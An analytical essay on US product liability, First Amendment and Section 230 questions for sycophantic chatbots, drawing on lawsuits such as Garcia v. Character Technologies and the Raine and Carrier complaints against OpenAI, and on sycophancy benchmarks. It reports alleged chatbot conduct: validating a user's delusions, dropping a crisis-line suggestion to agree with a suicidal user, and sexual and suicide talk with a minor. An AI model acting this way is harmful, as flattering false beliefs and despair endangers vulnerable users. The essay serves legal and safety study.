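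A chatbot fits the American definition of a product awkwardly. It resembles a service in that it is intangible and runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can change it at any time. But like a carmaker, the developer offers one design to millions of strangers who have no say in it. The usual reasons for strict liability apply to both companies, since each can study the risk and spread the cost of harm over all its customers, which a single customer cannot do.

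Product liability law can cover a physical object without covering the information in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after they consulted the book, ate wild mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, because liability without fault could deter people from sharing ideas. It also rejected the negligence claim, holding that a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy.

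The judges in *Winter* distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people follow, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might belong with the charts if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. That remark helps plaintiffs a little, although a personal conversation, such as one about a user's sister, is not much like a technical tool.

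Trial courts disagree about whether apps are products, as Sanchez explains in *Are Apps Products?* (2026). Judge Kuhl ruled that social media platforms are not products, but a Florida trial judge held in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022) that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one. The plaintiff, whom a Lyft driver had hit, alleged that the app had distracted the driver. The judge treated the app as a product because the claim did not depend on any idea the app conveyed.

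### The *Garcia* order

Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became dependent on Character.AI, an app whose users talk with invented characters, before he died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the motions to dismiss in an *Order* (2025) filed on May 21. She noted that courts generally do not treat words, images or ideas as products, citing cases in which families had blamed video games and Dungeons & Dragons for deaths.

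Conway then separated Garcia's complaints about content, meaning what the characters had said about sex and suicide, from her complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. Character.AI was therefore a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

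The causal step in this reasoning is weak. An age check might have kept a 14-year-old off the app, but he could have had much the same conversations with a character that had no human mannerisms. Almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot depends on some design choice, so if such a link were enough, the exception for ideas would exclude almost nothing.

The order is still useful to plaintiffs who complain of sycophancy, because Conway twice treated a general property of generated text as part of the design. One of the design choices she cited shows up mainly in the characters' messages, where, according to the complaint, they stutter to seem nervous and write sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh." In a separate part of the order, she allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, and identified the alleged defect as the humanlike nature of the language model itself. Libertarian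 Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* reads the product ruling more narrowly, as covering only age checks and content controls, and approves of it on that basis.

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida this claim requires outrageous conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact, and all the conduct here took place on a screen. It was also directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present. A user whom a chatbot had only flattered would be even less likely to succeed with this claim.

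Conway first held that Character Technologies could invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. The Supreme Court had once similarly let a beer seller assert the rights of young male customers. She then considered whether the characters' messages were speech. The defendants had compared them to video games and social media, but in her view they had not explained the similarity, or why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage." She did not hold that it was unprotected, and the company could have raised the issue again once there was evidence.

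The Tech Justice Law Project, which supported Garcia's suit, nevertheless announced that the First Amendment did not apply. Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025 (Rinkerman, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, 2026), and the parties settled six months later. *Garcia* therefore remains one trial judge's pleading-stage ruling under Florida law, and no other court has to follow it.

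### Applying the distinction to sycophancy

A missing age check is among the easiest alleged defects to classify, because a judge can assess it without reading any conversation and adding one would not change the model's answers. In May 2025, Goldman objected in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking one. The next month, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. That ruling weakens his objection, but it may not extend to general-purpose chatbots.

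Age checks do not make a chatbot less sycophantic, however. The man who suspects his neighbors is an adult, so the chatbot would still have agreed with him if it had checked his age. A developer that loses a case over age checks has a reason to add them but not to retrain its model.

A single false answer is much harder to call a product defect. If a user photographs a wild mushroom and the chatbot wrongly tells him it is safe to eat, his complaint is about a piece of information, as in *Winter*, and one mistake does not show a general fault in the model. He might have a better chance with a negligence claim than the plaintiffs in *Winter* did, because their publisher had only printed someone else's book, while the developer built the system that wrote the answer.

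When the error damages someone's reputation, courts can apply defamation law. ChatGPT falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as someone accused of embezzlement, and he sued OpenAI in Georgia. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, she found that ChatGPT's disclaimers meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors.

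A trained tendency to validate users is the hardest feature to classify as product design or speech. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that GPT-4o had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and led him to harass her, and that OpenAI had designed the model "to never say no" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, 2026). If she is right, the tendency came from training, existed before her ex-boyfriend used the model, and affected the answers every user got. Researchers could measure it in conversations on unrelated topics. But it could affect him only through sentences he read, so jurors would have to read them to decide whether it did.

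The compass in *Winter* suggests an argument for plaintiffs like her. A compass whose needle drifted toward whatever direction the hiker was facing would be defective because its reading would depend on the hiker, even though it would only give information and would sometimes be right. Plaintiffs can make the same point about a model whose answer depends on what the user hopes to hear. The comparison works best for factual questions, because a compass has one correct reading, and a question about a quarrel with a sister may have no single correct answer.

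Goldman calls the line between an app's defects and its ideas "illusory," because no one can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. That seems overstated for age checks, but it is a strong objection to a claim about sycophancy, since the defect shows only in what the model writes. A plaintiff who has only the transcript is in effect suing over a series of bad answers. Plaintiffs will probably do best if they prove that the model tends to be sycophantic with evidence from outside the victim's conversation, such as the developer's own tests and its records of what it rewarded in training. They could then use the transcript to show that this tendency affected the victim.

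### The First Amendment argument

A developer could lose the argument over products and still win on free speech, which can defeat negligence claims too. The case for protection has four steps:

1. Text that conveys ideas is speech, whatever tool produced it.
2. Someone with First Amendment rights has a stake in the text, either the developer as speaker or the user as listener.
3. An award of damages over the text restricts speech, as a statute would.
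4. The text falls into none of the narrow categories that the First Amendment leaves unprotected, such as incitement and defamation.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a free-speech group, defended the first step in a brief supporting an immediate appeal in *Garcia*. It argued that assembling words into an intelligible message is the essence of speech. It also pointed out that people are suing developers for defamation, which makes no sense if a chatbot's output is not speech. Clay Calvert's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that video games are speech because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue. It did not matter that players influence what happens, since readers of choose-your-own-adventure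 books do the same. Goldman also thinks Conway was plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech.

Opponents mostly dispute the second step. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model can produce countless opinions that neither its developer nor its user has held. In his view, its answers are not the developer's expression, just as a child's remarks are not her parents'. FIRE replies that developers choose the training material and reward certain answers so that the model produces what they intend. It quotes Garcia's own complaint, in which she blames the company's "deliberate programming decisions" for what the characters said.

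FIRE's account fits a developer that trains its model to be blunt, or to refuse to take sides on abortion, better than one whose model became sycophantic by accident. But a user's right to receive speech does not depend on what the developer intended, and Conway accepted that a company can invoke that right. For this reason, Calvert thinks Conway should not have relied on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, which concerned platforms' decisions about other people's posts. FIRE adds that Barrett wrote only for herself and suggested only that the answer "might" be different for AI.

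For the third step, the developers can point to decades of cases in which courts refused to hold the media responsible for what audiences did. FIRE cites *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), in which a federal judge in Florida rejected a claim that television had addicted a boy to violence. Courts in such cases worried that if broadcasters had to protect the most sensitive viewer, everyone would get blander programs. In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a federal judge in Illinois took a similar view of allegedly addictive game features, comparing the plaintiffs' position to a rule barring authors from ending chapters on cliffhangers.

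Garcia's lawyers answered that age checks and filters would not change what the chatbot expressed. They also argued that speech furthering harmful conduct is not protected, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The first argument does not work for sycophancy, because making a model flatter less changes what it writes.

A stronger reply is that a chatbot's answers are more like individual advice than publication. A television network sends the same program to everyone and cannot see who is watching, whereas a chatbot writes for one person, who may already have told it that he no longer takes his sister's calls. The developer could make it more careful with him without making it blander for others. The law already treats individual advice differently from publication. A doctor who gives a patient careless advice can be liable for malpractice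 although she has only spoken, and in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court described malpractice suits as a traditional way to regulate professional conduct. The analogy is imperfect because a chatbot has no license and owes no professional duties, but it shows that damages for harmful words can be constitutional.

The fourth step seems to hold in most sycophancy cases, because incitement covers only speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, and flattery almost never is. According to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, if chatbot output is protected as speech, most tort claims that cannot meet the incitement test would probably fail.

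Courts have divided over whether free-speech protections cover encouraging suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. Plaintiffs who rely on California's criminal statute will have to address both decisions. Surviving users who allege only delusions have no comparable exception to free-speech protections.

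Chatbot output can be protected speech and still give rise to liability. The law professor Daniel Lyons argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) that many chatbot outputs are protected speech, but he also thinks well-designed rules can survive a First Amendment challenge. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* describes intermediate scrutiny, a test in which a judge would ask whether a rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, whether it burdens substantially more speech than necessary, and whether it leaves other ways to communicate. Garcia's lawyers proposed the same test as a fallback. Conway's doubt that output is speech at all seems unlikely to last, so a sycophancy claim may well depend on whether a judge applies this test or a stricter one.

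Another federal court in Florida may have to address the issue in the lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University. One victim's widow has argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Whether a duty to agree less would regulate viewpoint

Judges are most suspicious of rules that favor one viewpoint over another. A legal duty to make models agree less could look like such a rule, since it would penalize a developer for the content of its model's answers about a user's opinions. FIRE fears that without First Amendment protection, people will use lawsuits to force developers to remove ideas they dislike.

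Whether liability would favor a viewpoint depends on how a court defines the duty. Suppose a model endorses a political claim 90% of the time when the user believes it and 20% of the time when the user doubts it. The 70-point gap is a measure of sycophancy. A developer could close the gap by having the model endorse the claim at the same rate for everyone, whether 90%, 20%, or anything in between. A duty that required only that the answer not depend on what the user believes would be close to viewpoint-neutral, because the court would leave the choice of answer to the developer.

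But it would not protect the man who suspects his neighbors, because a model that told everyone the porch lights were signals would have no gap and would still harm him. His complaint is that the chatbot confirmed a false belief. To enforce a duty against that, jurors would have to decide which of a user's beliefs are false, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. The porch lights are an easy case, but few judges would want a jury to decide whether a chatbot should have contradicted a user who believes that God wants him to give away his savings.

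A court could instead make the duty depend on signs of danger in the conversation, such as a user reporting that he has not slept for days or has cut off his family. The developer could then meet the duty if the model declined to confirm the user's belief, even if it did not call the belief false. Jurors would still need to read the conversation, but that alone should not make the duty a regulation of content. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the view that a rule regulates content whenever someone must read a message to apply it. The developer would still argue that the duty singles out agreement as one kind of message, and a judge might accept this.

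The objection that liability would chill speech is partly a prediction about how developers would respond. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* predicts that broad liability would make companies restrict what their models can say. It cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. A developer afraid of juries might have its chatbot refuse to discuss family quarrels or religion at all. That would reduce sycophancy on those subjects, but users would also lose the honest answers they might have received.

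### Section 230 and generated text

Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers depends on whether the developer is an "information content provider," defined as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains why this definition is hard to apply to a chatbot. The user asks the question but does not write the answer, the developer builds the model but does not compose each answer, and the model is not a legal person. The words "in part" largely resolve this difficulty, because the developer need not be the sole author.

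Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in 2023 that AI-generated text goes beyond what Section 230 protects, as GZERO Media's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI* reports. Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, agrees that it does not cover a chatbot's own output, according to Brown in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, but neither man's opinion binds a court.

On March 24, 2026, Judge Seeborg, who is also hearing the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230. Investors said they had lost money to scammers who advertised on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated more text and images around the scammers' promises of huge returns. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that although the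 scammers had inspired the new wording, it was "still the creation of Meta." The same day, he dismissed similar claims in *Suddeth v. Meta* because those plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread ads the scammers made themselves.

Three media lawyers, Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, argue that *Bouck* was wrong. They say a generative tool is neutral because its output depends on what the user enters and it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Other courts appear to be moving toward Judge Seeborg's position. Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026), a defense firm in *Garcia*, observed in July that courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least on motions to dismiss.

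Developers can make one argument about sycophancy that *Bouck* does not fully resolve. Goldman suggests that, under the ruling, Section 230 may still cover output that merely repeats what the user supplied. The man with the suspicious neighbors supplied the theory about the porch lights, so a developer could argue that the chatbot only repeated his own information. That argument works for a summary of his message, but much less well for a reply telling him that he notices what others overlook, because he did not write that judgment and it is the part that made him more confident.

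The investors in *Bouck* eventually lost in June, when Judge Seeborg dismissed their case under a federal statute that bars many state-law suits over false statements in securities trading. They had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta created the false ads, but that argument brought their case within the other statute. Chatbot developers face a similar problem. A company that defends its chatbot's answers as its own expression comes close to admitting that it is an information content provider. Goldman thinks Character Technologies had a reason to emphasize its users' right to receive speech, because it could then invoke the First Amendment without saying who the speaker was.

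## When sycophancy would count as a design defect

American states disagree on the standard a plaintiff must meet to prove a design defect. Some judge a design by what consumers expect, some by whether a safer design would have been worth adopting, and California lets plaintiffs use either test. Either test applies only if the court treats a chatbot as a product, which *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes as uncertain.

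### The legal tests

California's two tests come from the state supreme court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader at a building site when the load seemed to tip. He jumped out, and falling lumber hit him. His experts said the loader needed seat belts, a roll bar, and outriggers to steady it. The manufacturer's experts replied that he had used it on ground that was too steep and that a seat belt would have made it harder to escape.

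Under the consumer-expectations test, a plaintiff must show that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, and that he was using it as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen. The plaintiff does not always have to identify what went wrong inside the product, because circumstantial evidence can be enough.

The Supreme Court of California limited the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). The plaintiff had injured her ankles when another car hit her Camaro at an angle. The court reserved the test for cases in which users can tell from everyday experience that a product fell below minimum safety, such as when a car explodes while idling at a stoplight. Ordinary drivers don't know how a car's frame should behave in a particular angled collision, so the jury in *Soule* should have weighed risks against benefits instead.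 Where the consumer-expectations test applies, the manufacturer may not defend itself with expert evidence that its design was a sensible compromise.

A complex product can still fall under the test, and in two California air bag cases the manner of the failure seems to have mattered more than the technology. In *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999), an air bag injured a driver by going off in a minor collision, and an appeals court held that consumers have no everyday experience of how air bags deploy. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), the air bag failed to open in a frontal collision, and another panel thought that consumers might well have minimum expectations about that.

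California's second test is called risk-benefit. The plaintiff proves that the design caused his injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California listed five factors for jurors to consider:

- how serious the danger is;
- how likely it is;
- whether a safer design was feasible;
- what the safer design would have cost;
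- what the product and its users would have lost by the change.

The court put this burden on manufacturers because they have the technical information. If jurors find the evidence evenly balanced, the manufacturer loses. But the court explained in *Soule* that the manufacturer does not have to show that it chose the safest possible design.

Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)* requires the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible one at acceptable cost, could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and that "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe." Henderson and Twerski, the law professors who drafted the section, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the rule that most American courts already followed. They say that plaintiffs need an alternative design in most cases but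 not all, and they reject the consumer expectations test as unworkable on its own. Clune (2024), who wants courts to reconsider that test, reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half the states have abandoned or restricted it.

A negligent design claim depends instead on how carefully the company designed the product, given what it knew or should have known. A manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution has a good defense to this claim, but under *Barker* it can still be strictly liable if jurors conclude in hindsight that the design was unsafe. The estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother each bring both negligence and strict liability claims over the design, according to Courthouse News.

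### What the complaints say is wrong with GPT-4o

Adam Raine's parents and Kristie Carrier, whose 24-year-old daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025, allege that GPT-4o fails both of California's tests for a design defect and that OpenAI designed it negligently. No jury has heard these allegations.

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* details the features, including sycophancy, shared by the coordinated suits. OpenAI turned GPT-4o's memory on by default, and the Raines say it built a psychiatric profile of their son that shaped the chatbot's replies to him. They also quote humanlike phrases from the chatbot, such as "I'm here for you." They put his use at more than 650 messages a day by the end, although two other passages in the complaint put it at more than 300.

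Both complaints accuse OpenAI of cutting months of safety testing to one week to launch GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google presented a rival model. Carrier adds that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, and that some of that model's dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. The Raines infer from a later OpenAI report that the company had tested GPT-4o on self-harm with single prompts. The model scored 100% on those tests, but only 73.5% when OpenAI later used multi-turn conversations.

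The Raines also argue that OpenAI had safeguards but used them for other purposes, such as protecting copyright. Under its February 2025 rules, ChatGPT had to refuse requests for copyrighted material, but when a user was at risk of suicide, it was to "take extra care" and never quit the conversation. They say OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nothing ended the conversations or notified his parents.

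Much of this has little to do with sycophancy. The safer design that the Raines describe in most detail is a flat refusal to discuss self-harm, which they say was ChatGPT's rule until May 2024. OpenAI could restore that rule without making the model less agreeable on any other subject. The man with the suspicious neighbors, who has never mentioned suicide, would get the same replies as before.

Carrier's *Complaint* contains a clearer example of sycophancy. She alleges that GPT-4o suggested a crisis line to her daughter, then dropped the suggestion when her daughter called such services useless, and agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous." Its advice changed to match the user's opinion. The complaint is weaker on the consumer-expectations test. It states that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions," but the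 conversations it describes are about despair, not delusions.

OpenAI responded to the Raines that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. Under *Barker*, a manufacturer has to allow for foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. The *First Amended Complaint* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach." Given that statement, it is hard to call confiding in a chatbot unforeseeable. Deliberately getting around a safeguard would be a better example of misuse, although a developer can often foresee that too.

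### One model, two versions

Suppose a developer runs two versions of a model through the same 100 scripted dialogues. In the first 50 the user believes something false, and in the other 50 the user is right. Version A endorses the false belief in 30 of the first 50 and contradicts a correct user in 2 of the others. Version B endorses the false belief in 8 and contradicts a correct user in 6. The developer releases version A, which tells the man that his neighbors' porch lights are signals.

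Under the consumer-expectations test, version B hardly matters. If the judge allows the test, jurors decide whether version A was less safe for him than ordinary users would expect, and the developer cannot defend it by arguing that version B makes more mistakes of another kind. His lawyers might cite *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985), discussed in *Soule*, in which a court applied the test to tampons that allegedly caused toxic shock syndrome. Experts had to explain the illness, but the plaintiff was entitled to expect that such a harmless-looking product would not make her seriously ill. People who use a chatbot to draft emails could similarly expect that it would not seriously harm them.

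The developer would answer that nobody has everyday experience of how a language model should respond to paranoia that develops over months. The developer probably has the better argument about ordinary sycophancy, but a chatbot that encourages a child to harm himself is much closer to a car that explodes at a stoplight. The consumer-expectations test also offers less protection as people get used to a fault, because once everyone knows that chatbots flatter, the ordinary consumer expects it. In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California refused to let the public's low expectations of a dangerous product reduce the manufacturer's responsibility. A plaintiff facing this problem can turn to the risk-benefit test.

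Under that test, version B is good evidence that a safer design was feasible, because it makes 14 mistakes in the scripted dialogues and version A makes 32. But users may be wrong much less often in real conversations than in the scripts. Suppose they are wrong in 5% of 1,000 conversations. At the same error rates, version A would endorse 30 false beliefs and version B only 8, but wrongful contradictions would rise from 38 with version A to 114 with version B. Version B would therefore prevent 22 endorsements and add 76 wrongful contradictions. It would do less harm overall only if the average endorsement did more than about 3.5 times as much harm as the average wrongful contradiction.

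That ratio is plausible when the false belief concerns a user's medication or family. But most false beliefs concern less important things, and contradicting a user who is right can also be dangerous, for instance if she really does have a stalker. In California, the developer would have to persuade the jury that version A was worth its risks. The developer also has the records of what users talk about.

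In a state that follows section 2(b), the man has to prove the case for version B. If the developer built that version and shelved it, discovery may give him most of the evidence he needs. If nobody built it, he has to pay experts to show that someone could have, which leads to the factual dispute over whether developers can measure and reduce sycophancy. If the jurors cannot decide whether the extra contradictions outweigh the benefit, the developer wins under section 2(b) but would lose in California on the same evidence.

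In a negligence case, the man has a strong claim if the developer saw both sets of results before release and chose version A because users rated it more highly. If the developer never ran the test, the man must show that a careful developer would have done so. If nobody could have foreseen the danger at the time, the negligence claim probably fails, but a California jury applying the risk-benefit test could still consider what people learned later.

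| Test | Who has the burden | Main facts | Role of version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | Plaintiff | What ordinary users assume about safety, and how version A treated him | Almost none |
| California risk-benefit | Plaintiff on cause, developer on benefits and risks | Harm from endorsing false beliefs, set against what users gain from version A | Evidence that a safer design was feasible, and of what users would lose |
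| Section 2(b) | Plaintiff | Whether version B was feasible and reasonable, and whether omitting it left version A not reasonably safe | Essential in most cases |
| Negligent design | Plaintiff | What the developer knew or should have tested before release | Strong evidence if the developer had seen the results |

California's two tests can also give different results. According to the notes to the state's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the tests "do not serve as defenses to one another." A design can be defective because it fails to meet consumers' expectations, even if its benefits outweigh its risks. Releasing version B would therefore not fully protect the developer in California, because version B still endorses 8 false beliefs and one of the users who hold them might be badly hurt. Under section 2(b), that user would usually have to propose a version C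 that was better still.

### Objections

Engineers choose what to reward in training, which instructions to give the model and which tests it must pass before release. Those are design decisions even if their combined effect surprised the engineers and even if, as a developer may argue, no one wrote code telling the model to flatter anyone. California also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, under section 1714.46(b) of its Civil Code, which Carrier quotes in her *Complaint*. The company can still argue that its design was reasonable or that something else caused the injury.

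Many defective designs fail only occasionally. Barker's experts thought his loader was too narrow, and they did not have to claim that it tipped on every lift. A chatbot's design can likewise be defective even though its output varies. But the same message can get a flattering reply on one occasion and a sensible one on the next, so a single bad transcript might be bad luck, and the plaintiff needs to show how often the chatbot flatters. If the developer repeated the 100 dialogues, the counts would change somewhat, but a gap between 30 and 8 is far too large to be luck. The rise from 2 wrongful contradictions to 6 could easily be luck, so a developer that relied on it would need a bigger test.

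The variation is more of a problem in the individual case, because version B might have endorsed the man's theory too. If all 8 of version B's endorsements came in dialogues where version A also endorsed the false belief, version B would have avoided 22 of version A's 30, or 73%. That would be enough to show that version B would more likely than not have answered one such message differently, but not that the man would have stayed well.

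Many users want a warm chatbot, and under *Barker*, jurors may consider what those users would lose if the design changed. In an October 2025 post that the Raines reproduce in their *First Amended Complaint*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health. He acknowledged that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. Those users did lose something, but a chatbot can be kind without endorsing a false belief. The developer would have to show either that users benefit from the endorsement itself, or that it could not reduce endorsement without losing the warmth. High user ratings would not be enough to show a benefit, since the people in Myra Cheng's experiments preferred the model that left them less willing to make amends.

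A more serious objection is that one model has to serve everyone. A developer could show that millions of people enjoy version A without harm, and argue that it should not have to design for its most fragile users. General Motors made a similar argument in *Soule*, complaining that the consumer-expectations test invites jurors to think about the injured person instead of all users. The Supreme Court of California kept the test but confined it to expectations that ordinary users share, so a vulnerable user cannot rely on his own unusual needs. Such a user can do better under the risk-benefit test, because a few very serious injuries can outweigh a small benefit to many people.

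A chatbot also does not have to treat all its users alike. Lull had to sell the same loader for level ground and for slopes, but a developer could use version A for most conversations and switch to version B when a conversation shows signs of danger. If the Raines are right about the 377 flagged messages, OpenAI already had software that could recognize some users in danger. This approach would miss people who hide their distress, however, and irritate some who are well.

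Finally, the model keeps changing, so it is not obvious which version is the product. Both complaints allege that GPT-4o was defective when it left OpenAI's "exclusive control," but that phrase fits a physical product such as a loader better than a model that runs on OpenAI's own computers. The simplest answer is that the product is the version that produced the replies, which the developer should be able to identify from its records. But harm that builds up over months can involve several versions. Carrier lists updates to GPT-4o in November 2024, in January 2025 and in every month from April to July 2025, and alleges that they turned appropriate replies into dangerous ones.

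One of her examples predates the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more agreeable. She cites a reply in which GPT-4o sided with Alice against her girlfriend's mother as evidence of how the model behaved after the update, but the reply is dated April 21 and OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24. The reply is better evidence that GPT-4o's ordinary versions were already sycophantic, which may be more useful to her.

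Plaintiffs can avoid the problem by choosing a tendency that every relevant version shared and testing each version for it. This works only if the developer kept the old versions and a judge lets the plaintiffs' experts run them. Frequent updates also help plaintiffs argue that a safer design would have been inexpensive, whatever the rules on using later fixes as evidence. OpenAI needed only about a day to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o for all its users, while Lull would have had to fit outriggers to its loaders one at a time.

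## Whether a less sycophantic model was feasible

To prove that the developer could have built version B, the man with the suspicious neighbors would need an expert to testify that developers can measure sycophancy and reduce it without otherwise making the model worse. The developer would call an expert to dispute this. Courts generally judge feasibility at the time of sale, so both experts would also have to address which methods existed when GPT-4o was on the market.

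### How researchers measure sycophancy

Some tests check whether a model gives way under pressure. In SycEval, a program asks a factual question, disputes the model's answer and records its response. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes "regressive" sycophancy, in which the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one, from "progressive" sycophancy, in which it drops a wrong answer for a correct one. A model that never changed its answers would show no regressive sycophancy, but users couldn't correct its mistakes. Aaron Fanous and colleagues introduced SycEval in early 2025 and tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Overall, the models switched to a wrong answer under pressure in about 15% of cases and to a correct one in about 44%.

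Another kind of test compares a model's judgment of a user's conduct with human judgments. ELEPHANT, from Myra Cheng's group, uses posts from the online forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault. According to *SyPS* (2026), one part of the test contains only posts in which readers blamed the poster, and a model counts as sycophantic when it clears the poster. A model that condemned everyone would get a perfect score on this part, so an expert should also test it on posts in which readers sided with the poster. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) notes that Cheng's group has also found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when the conduct is unsafe or unethical.

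Neither test resembles months of conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality. Researchers can get closer by using one model to simulate the user. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios, including one about an adult who feels persecuted by the neighbors. The simulated users deteriorated in stages taken from clinical models of conditions such as psychosis. Another model graded about 140,000 replies from GPT-5 and three open-weight models, and classified 37% of them as making further harm more likely. That figure pools four quite different models, so it is not an estimate for ChatGPT. The grading model was given each reply without the conversation before it, so it could have missed harm that built up gradually.

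OpenAI runs tests in which the simulated user adapts to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a developer's report on a model's testing) dated August 6, gives the share of replies that complied with the company's safety policies:

| Topic | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
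| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

A newer model is not always safer. OpenAI said the August model was largely comparable to its predecessor, except for a statistically significant decline in performance on self-harm. It also said it saw no increase in undesirable replies in live experiments.

Heavy users can also encounter violations even when a high share of replies comply. If 98.1% of replies comply and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 62% chance of containing at least one violation. The chance in ordinary use should be much lower, because real failures probably cluster in certain conversations and OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult. The test also measures compliance with policy, which only partly overlaps with sycophancy.

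Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes direct scores for sycophancy. An investigator model conducted about 4,100 sessions with the new model, and a judge model rated the transcripts, scoring "encouragement of user delusion" separately from ordinary flattery. Anthropic concluded that the new model was less sycophantic overall than its earlier models. It cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, which is what a court weighing version A against version B would want. But it also acknowledges limited coverage of very long conversations, the kind most of the plaintiffs describe.

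### Changing what training rewards

Rewarding a model for approval can make it sycophantic, so an obvious fix is to penalize sycophancy during the same training. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and made the score part of the reward. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052, and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

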